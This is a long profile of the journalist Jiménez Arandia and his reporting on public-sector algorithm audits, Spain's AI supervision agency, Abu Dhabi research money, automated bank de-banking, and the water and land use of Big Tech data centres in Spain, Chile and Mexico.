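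Independence limits an auditor's access. Eticas calls its work on VioGén an adversarial audit, which generally means that outsiders examine a system without its owner's cooperation. Dribia worked for the department that runs RisCanvi, so it could compare scores with what prisoners later did. It reported embarrassing results even though the department was paying it. The best arrangement would give the same access to an auditor who doesn't depend on the department and has no replacement model to recommend.

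Of the proposals, keeping expertise in-house has the strongest support from the audit. Dribia found that RisCanvi's software had no documentation and depended entirely on one consultant at an outside supplier, who had to handle any query or change. Jiménez Arandia had warned in the guide that when a system fails, the tools to repair it are often in private hands. He wants administrations to train their staff to understand and supervise algorithms, and to make better use of the knowledge they already have. Suárez-Gonzalo objects to administrations buying a system from one company and asking another to judge whether it works. For purchased systems, Boet proposes standard contract clauses with stricter safeguards.

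Jiménez Arandia wants public bodies to make their algorithm registers more informative. He values registers but finds the existing ones disappointing. They mostly list harmless systems or give very limited information, and they leave out impact assessments, which would show how the systems affect vulnerable groups. Sánchez Monedero wants the information to be clear enough for people to challenge a result without hiring a specialist.

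Spain's Supreme Court moved partway toward his position in September 2025, when its BOSCO judgment, on the program for electricity discounts, made it harder for public administrations to keep source code secret. The judgment gives applicants a better argument for obtaining RisCanvi's code and documentation, which Dribia had already recommended publishing. It could also help someone seeking the VioGén formula, which López Ossorio declined to give AlgorithmWatch in 2020. Police and prison authorities may still argue that disclosure would help people manipulate the scores, as the social security IT department did in 2026.

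Even full access to the code wouldn't provide everything he wants in a register. RisCanvi's code would show how much a drug problem adds to a prisoner's score, but it wouldn't show that the short version missed every prisoner who broke a sentence. Finding that out required records of what happened to the prisoners afterwards, and Dribia also recommended that the Catalan administration collect such records systematically.

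The guide's last proposal is to repair the harm that automated systems have already done to people. Governments have mostly offered money, as Australia did after its Robodebt system wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people on benefits. Jiménez Arandia thinks money can't make up for the emotional and moral damage. He suggests meetings where neighbourhood or community groups could question the politicians and technicians responsible. He takes the idea from restorative justice, which focuses more on victims' needs than on punishment. He admits that this is largely unexplored, and the guide cites no administration that has tried it for an algorithm.

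## What has he done with AlgorithmWatch, and where has his reporting gone since?

AlgorithmWatch is a German NGO that investigates automated systems and campaigns for them to benefit the public. Jiménez Arandia has written two articles for it, both on the Spanish government's AI policy. Since his 2024 fellowship there, he has mostly covered data centres, which house the servers that AI runs on.

### Spain's AI supervision agency

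His first article for AlgorithmWatch, *What to expect from Europe’s first AI oversight agency*, came out on 1 February 2023, two months before the INSS series. It described the plans for AESIA, a Spanish agency that would supervise the algorithms of companies and public bodies and enforce the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation. He drew on a public tender from December 2022 and on interviews with officials, researchers and activists.

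The article's introduction describes the plan as "very industry-friendly". Companies could volunteer for a "regulatory sandbox", a trial of the coming rules. The consultancy Deloitte and the association OdiseIA had drafted the guides for it. Companies could also apply for a voluntary quality seal and use a web tool to assess their own systems. Civil society had a much smaller role. In September 2022 more than fifty organisations had asked to help design the agency. Carme Artigas, then secretary of state for digitisation, met several of their representatives, but four months later the government had not contacted them again.

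The self-assessment tool is the weaker part of this evidence, because the AI Act itself lets most makers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. It is harder to defend the treatment of the organisations and the government's decision to hire outside firms to define the agency's internal processes. David Cabo, co-director of Civio, told Jiménez Arandia that knowledge bought this way would not stay in the agency. The RisCanvi audit later found the same problem in Catalonia.

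Artigas's legal adviser, Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, responded to the criticism by saying the sandbox would show where discrimination can occur, so that the government could try to reduce it. The government planned a staff of 40 officials with technical, administrative and legal backgrounds, and the digital rights activist Judith Membrives asked how they would observe the social effects of AI. Ruiz de Toledo didn't rule out bringing in other professionals, but he said doing so would be difficult to justify in a public body.

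The agency took longer to start than Artigas's team had hoped. The government formally established it at the end of August 2023 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) but did not present it in A Coruña, its home city, until June 2024. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced that the agency would now begin recruiting "multidisciplinary" staff (*José Luis Escrivá*, 2024), which suggests some progress on Membrives's point. By August 2025 the agency had around 30 professionals (AESIA, 2025), still fewer than the 40 planned three years earlier, and it assessed its own work on supervision and AI literacy positively (AESIA, 2025). Its director is Ignasi Belda, whom MAPFRE Global Risks, an insurer's magazine, describes as a specialist in managing AI.

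The rules around the agency were still developing in 2026. According to LexBlog, Spanish legislation from that year incorporates the AI Act into national law and emphasizes coordinated supervision and the accountability of public bodies. That emphasis matters for the government algorithms Jiménez Arandia covers. In 2023 the government had promised good-practice manuals for systems already in use, including RisCanvi and VioGén.

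### Abu Dhabi's research money

His second article for AlgorithmWatch, *Abu Dhabi petrodollars land in European AI but opacity sparks criticism*, followed an agreement Spain signed in March 2023. Under it, Adia Lab, a research centre belonging to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, would open its European headquarters in Granada and run joint programmes with Spanish universities. Three researchers left the Spanish government's AI advisory board in response. One of them, Carles Sierra, who directs a public AI research institute, objected to a joint venture with a fund controlled by a government known for violating human rights. He also complained that the board had learned of the deal from the media.

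A high-level source told Jiménez Arandia that the fund had pledged about five million euros for its work in Spain. The Spanish government declined to say how much its partners would invest, and Adia Lab did not reply to his questions. Artigas had defended the deal in an interview elsewhere, saying that "diplomatic relations are one thing, activism is another, and science is another". She said Spanish scientists would be free to work under ethical principles.

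The article makes a good case that the deal was opaque. The fund has never disclosed how much it manages, although the lowest estimates exceed 700 billion dollars, and the "leading" centre that Spain announced had been active only since December 2022. There is less evidence that the money would do harm. Kristian Ulrichsen, a Middle East researcher at Rice University, described how the Emirates use AI to predict and suppress dissent at home, but the planned Spanish projects concerned public health, climate economics and AI whose results people can interpret. Five million euros is less than a thousandth of one percent of the fund. Ulrichsen thought the Emirates wanted a quick way to develop their own AI research, a more modest aim than exporting surveillance.

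### The fellowship and "False Positives"

AlgorithmWatch announced that Jiménez Arandia would focus his 2024 fellowship on discriminatory practices by Spanish insurers. It lists no article by him on that subject, and his later profiles don't mention one. He may have dropped the subject or published his work on it elsewhere. The known result of his fellowship year is a podcast about banks.

AlgorithmWatch made the three-part series *False Positives* with the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) after a six-month investigation. The episodes, released on 1, 2 and 3 January 2025, cover de-banking, which is when a bank blocks or closes a customer's account, sometimes after an automated alert.

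Jiménez Arandia was one of nine people credited with reporting and research. The others were Naiara Bellio, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, Yasir Gökce, Mayra Russo and Mathilde Saliou for AlgorithmWatch, and Benoît Pelegrin, Burcin Gercek and Michaëla Cancela-Kieffer for AFP. Bellio and Cancela-Kieffer were also the editors in chief. Alex Cadier hosted the series, Camille Kauffmann edited it, Nicolas Vair wrote the music, and seven translators worked on it. The credits don't list who reported which case.

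The law requires banks to watch for money laundering and terrorist financing. Their software scans customers' profiles and transactions, compares them with data from many other sources, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. A specialist is then supposed to review the alert. Jacques Sudre, chief compliance officer of La Banque Postale in France, said 17,000 to 20,000 people do this work in Paris alone.

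Few customers launder money, so many alerts will concern innocent people. Reviewers also have a strong reason to act on an alert, because the bank may face an enormous fine if they clear a criminal but only a complaint if they close an innocent customer's account. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, said that investigators "choose to err on the safe side" for this reason.

Atilio Andrade is an Ecuadorian whose customers used his small business in Valencia to send money abroad. Bellio writes in AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* that Andrade's bank blocked his accounts without explaining why. He moved to another bank, which froze his accounts almost immediately. He fought the banks for two years. After months of asking, he learned that the second bank had mistakenly recorded his transfers as currency exchange. An expert told the team that banks treat currency exchange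 as high-risk, so the label might have triggered the automated system repeatedly.

The team could not establish that an algorithm had closed Andrade's accounts. His first bank denied using AI for closures. After the reporters obtained compliance documents showing that it used automated systems to detect suspicious operations, the bank said that algorithms were involved but a person always made the final decision. Its first answer was therefore misleading at best. It is still unclear what happened to Andrade, because nobody outside the bank saw the alert, if there was one, or the reviewer's reasons for acting on it. At the second bank, a clerk may have chosen the wrong category by mistake, and the software may then have worked as designed.

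The podcast gives no error rate either. Bellio writes that mistakes like these are "very common", and the series' introduction says there could be thousands of victims. But a count of closed accounts includes some that banks had good reason to close. To find the error rate, someone would need to check a sample of closures against the banks' files. In the INSS investigation, Jiménez Arandia could at least request the agency's evaluations under the transparency law, but private banks don't have to answer such requests.

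The third episode deals with a different kind of mistake, in which an algorithm matches the right person to a false accusation. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't prevent this. Data brokers collect online accusations against refugees and dissidents, and banks use them to assess risk. An authoritarian government can therefore damage an opponent's finances abroad by publishing an accusation at home.

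### From algorithms to data centres

The *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*, by the Global Investigative Journalism Network and the Pulitzer Center, sorts stories about AI into four subjects: data, computing power, models and applications. Most of Jiménez Arandia's earlier work was about models and their applications. In late 2023 he began to investigate computing power, starting with a proposed Meta data centre in Talavera de la Reina, a town in central Spain with high unemployment. Meta planned the centre there after the Netherlands rejected a similar project.

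His April 2024 article about it, *Dry Land for Thirsty Data* in the Green European Journal, reported a projected need for 665.4 million litres of drinking water a year in a river basin with recurrent droughts. After warnings from the water supply agency, Meta presented a new plan that would use 24% less, or about 506 million litres a year, partly by cooling the servers with dry air.

Jiménez Arandia says in the Pulitzer Center's *How We Investigated the Backyard of AI in Spain, Chile, and Mexico* (2025) that a video of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, convinced him in October 2024 that the subject needed a longer investigation. Schmidt said he would rather bet on AI solving climate change than limit its development. Weeks later, Jiménez Arandia began a Pulitzer Center AI Accountability Fellowship, which ran into 2025 and paid for a project on Amazon, Microsoft and Google in Aragón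 (Spain), Santiago (Chile) and Querétaro (Mexico).

He had already been trying for months to find out how much water Amazon used at three data centres it opened in Aragón in 2022. Starting in June 2024, he sent records requests to local councils, the regional and national governments, and the European Commission. He asked councils how water use had changed across the industrial estates where the centres stand, hoping they would not refuse on the grounds of Amazon's commercial secrets. Pulitzer Center's *Measuring AI's Environmental Impact Isn't Easy* (2025) reports that only one of three municipalities gave him figures, which covered just cooling. Several officials said Amazon had made them sign confidentiality agreements. The Spanish government referred him to the EU, which refused to share its data because of "commercial interests".

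In March 2025, he used the one set of figures his request had produced to report that one of the centres was using much more water than Amazon had acknowledged. By his account, the company confirmed this a few days later and admitted to using 48% more than it had previously reported. But SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water* reports that Amazon had asked the regional government in December for permission to use 48% more at the three centres. Amazon seems to have already put the number in its application, so his article probably drew attention to it rather than making the company disclose it.

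Amazon said it had underestimated how many very hot days there would be. Aragón's president, Jorge Azcón, went further in defending the company. Aragón Digital's *Azcón on AWS data centers* (2025) reported that same month that he had dismissed criticism as disinformation and said the centres would return water.

Amazon's plans for the region go well beyond these three centres. Once complete, the planned centres would use 10,900 GWh of electricity a year, according to La Marea, compared with 9,679 GWh for the whole of Aragón in 2023. Under the plan, water use is estimated at about 756 million litres, or 0.07 litres per kilowatt-hour. Amazon (2026) gives an average of 0.12 litres for its centres in Europe, and at that rate the Aragón centres would need about 1.3 billion litres. They may turn out to be unusually efficient, but Amazon's earlier estimate for the region was too low.

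### The El País special

For the other two countries, Jiménez Arandia recruited local journalists, Muriel Alarcón in Chile and Daniela Dib in Mexico. They began work in January 2025, and he joined them that spring for three weeks of reporting. Sofía Yanjarí and Demian Chávez took photographs there, and Albert García took them in Spain. Fernanda Buffa and Alexandra Waddell of the Pulitzer Center traced the companies' Mexican subsidiaries, and the data journalist Eduard Martín-Borregón searched earlier replies to records requests.

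El País published the resulting special in August 2025. The English version, Pulitzer Center's *The Backyard of AI* (2025), draws on more than fifty interviews and examines more than a dozen large data centres. It accuses the three companies of taking water from areas with severe drought and seizing land under "a veil of secrecy", usually with the help of local authorities. The companies declined in-depth interviews.

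In Querétaro, the team obtained a permit that lets a Microsoft subsidiary pump 25 million litres of groundwater a year from an overexploited aquifer. Nearby communities sometimes go up to 15 days without running water. On the same day, a property company received a permit to pump 575 million litres from a well 500 metres away, but the reporters don't show that Microsoft uses it. Microsoft did not answer their questions. Marco del Prete, the state's secretary of sustainable development, said he had no authority to ask a data centre how it cools its servers.

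The permit proves that Microsoft may take water from a depleted aquifer, but it doesn't explain the shortages. The article gives the aquifer's deficit as 56.9 million litres, which is probably a slip for cubic metres, since the neighbouring well alone may extract ten times that many litres. If so, Microsoft's documented share of the deficit is less than 0.1%. The geographer Lorena García Estrada suspects that the company has access to other wells, because firms often get water through the industrial parks where they operate. Drought and two decades of industrial growth are also likely causes. Some residents said the supply had been getting worse since the pandemic, well before Microsoft's centres opened in 2024.

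The Chilean part is the best documented. In Huechuraba, a working-class district of Santiago, residents opposed 24 high-voltage towers that would cross their only green space, near a planned Amazon data centre. The unknown company that had proposed the towers withdrew the plan, and Amazon denied any connection to them. Patricio Hernández, a resident, collected records suggesting there was one, and the reporters checked them against the land registry. A property company founded in March 2022 had bought the data centre site and then, in March 2023, land on the hill where the towers would stand. That August it sold the data centre site to Amazon's Chilean subsidiary.

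These records establish a business link between Amazon and the owner of the hill, but they don't include a contract or message showing that Amazon ordered the second purchase. The special says the business group "appears" to be helping the company. Jiménez Arandia is less careful in his later account of the reporting, where he says the chronology demonstrates that Amazon hides its identity to avoid resistance. Amazon declined to comment on its ties to the group, but said it was committed to being a good neighbour.

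The team also visited Cerrillos, another part of Santiago, where residents had fought a Google data centre for years. An environmental court ruled in 2024 that the assessment had left out the data centre's likely effect on the city's aquifer. Google had already withdrawn the project, and told the reporters that any new one would use air cooling.

In Aragón, residents of the village of Cuarte received letters about expropriating land, including the plots where their homes stand, for an underground cable to an Amazon centre. After they protested, Amazon promised to move the cable, and a spokesperson told El País that it had changed the route. Residents also feared that Amazon's planned wells would dry up their springs. The company said the wells were backup sources under strict regulation, and the river authority said the applications were at an early stage.

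According to an internal Amazon document, each of the three existing centres had no more than 20 direct employees in October 2021. Amazon replied that this no longer reflected its workforce but gave no current number. The objection is fair, because the document dates from the testing phase. Amazon (2026) attributes 4,200 full-time jobs in Aragón to its direct investment, but this broader figure doesn't measure how many people work inside a finished centre.

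Public information has improved since then, but unevenly. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had begun publishing water and power figures for individual sites, while Amazon ranked last for disclosure. In August 2026 the Spanish government proposed that data centres meet the strictest European efficiency standards and back 80% of their electricity use, hour by hour, with new renewable generation, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *El Gobierno plantea impulsar los centros de datos sostenibles, eficientes y soberanos* (2026). Campaigners had been asking for more, and one group, Tu Nube Seca Mi Río, wanted a moratorium on new centres.

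### Advice to reporters, and the work of 2026

In an August 2025 essay for Tactical Tech, Jiménez Arandia describes his methods for reaching general readers. He recommends finding an affected person, such as Jesús, and talking to a wide range of other sources. For a story about an AI tool for teenagers, he advises interviewing its engineers, but also teachers, sociologists, families and the teenagers themselves. He says graphics can help readers understand a complicated system, but advises making them with data reporters and designers so that they are accurate.

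A month later he added lessons from the data-centre project. He tells reporters to work in teams, choose one region or company, and look for permits and environmental assessments even when everything seems secret. Assessments can run to more than a hundred pages. The company usually pays for them, so reporters should check them against other evidence. He also recommends visiting the sites, even though guards won't let anyone in, because his visits to Aragón helped him understand and partly verify the technical documents.

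His last lesson, to build alliances with researchers and local resistance groups, carries some risk because the groups want to stop the projects. They also know a great deal about them, and in Chile residents had read thousands of pages before any reporter arrived. Checking Hernández's records independently was the right way to handle this risk. Personal stories need the same care. Describing a woman who lives beside a data centre and has no running water suggests that the centre is the cause, which the documents may not support. In Pulitzer Center's *Behind the Story* (2026), an interview from August, Jiménez Arandia says it will take a few more years to see the full environmental effects of these centres.

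He has continued to bring the investigation to new audiences. *Chile* (Jimenez Arandia and Alarcón, 2025), an episode of the Spanish-language podcast El hilo produced by Mariana Zúñiga, reports on that country's data centres. He also developed some of the materials for the GIJN guide with the journalists Karen Hao and Laís Martins. The guide uses El Confidencial's RisCanvi story as an example. According to the guide, the reporters found that the model gave certain groups higher scores because of discriminatory or irrelevant factors. The official audit of the full version of the tool was less critical.

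On 6 May 2026 he organised and moderated a public debate in Zaragoza, with Pulitzer Center support, alongside related events in Mexico and Chile. Pulitzer Center's *Politics, Energy, and Resistance in the “Virginia of Europe”* (2026) lists the four speakers: the sociologist Lorién Jiménez, the scientist Alicia Valero, Jesús García Usón of the left-wing party Izquierda Unida, and Cristina García of a citizens' group that opposes what it calls the plunder of water. Valero presented her team's estimates of the energy, water and land the industry will need in Aragón over the next decade. Jiménez Arandia wanted speakers who produce independent knowledge about the industry, and the panel had nobody from the companies or the regional government.
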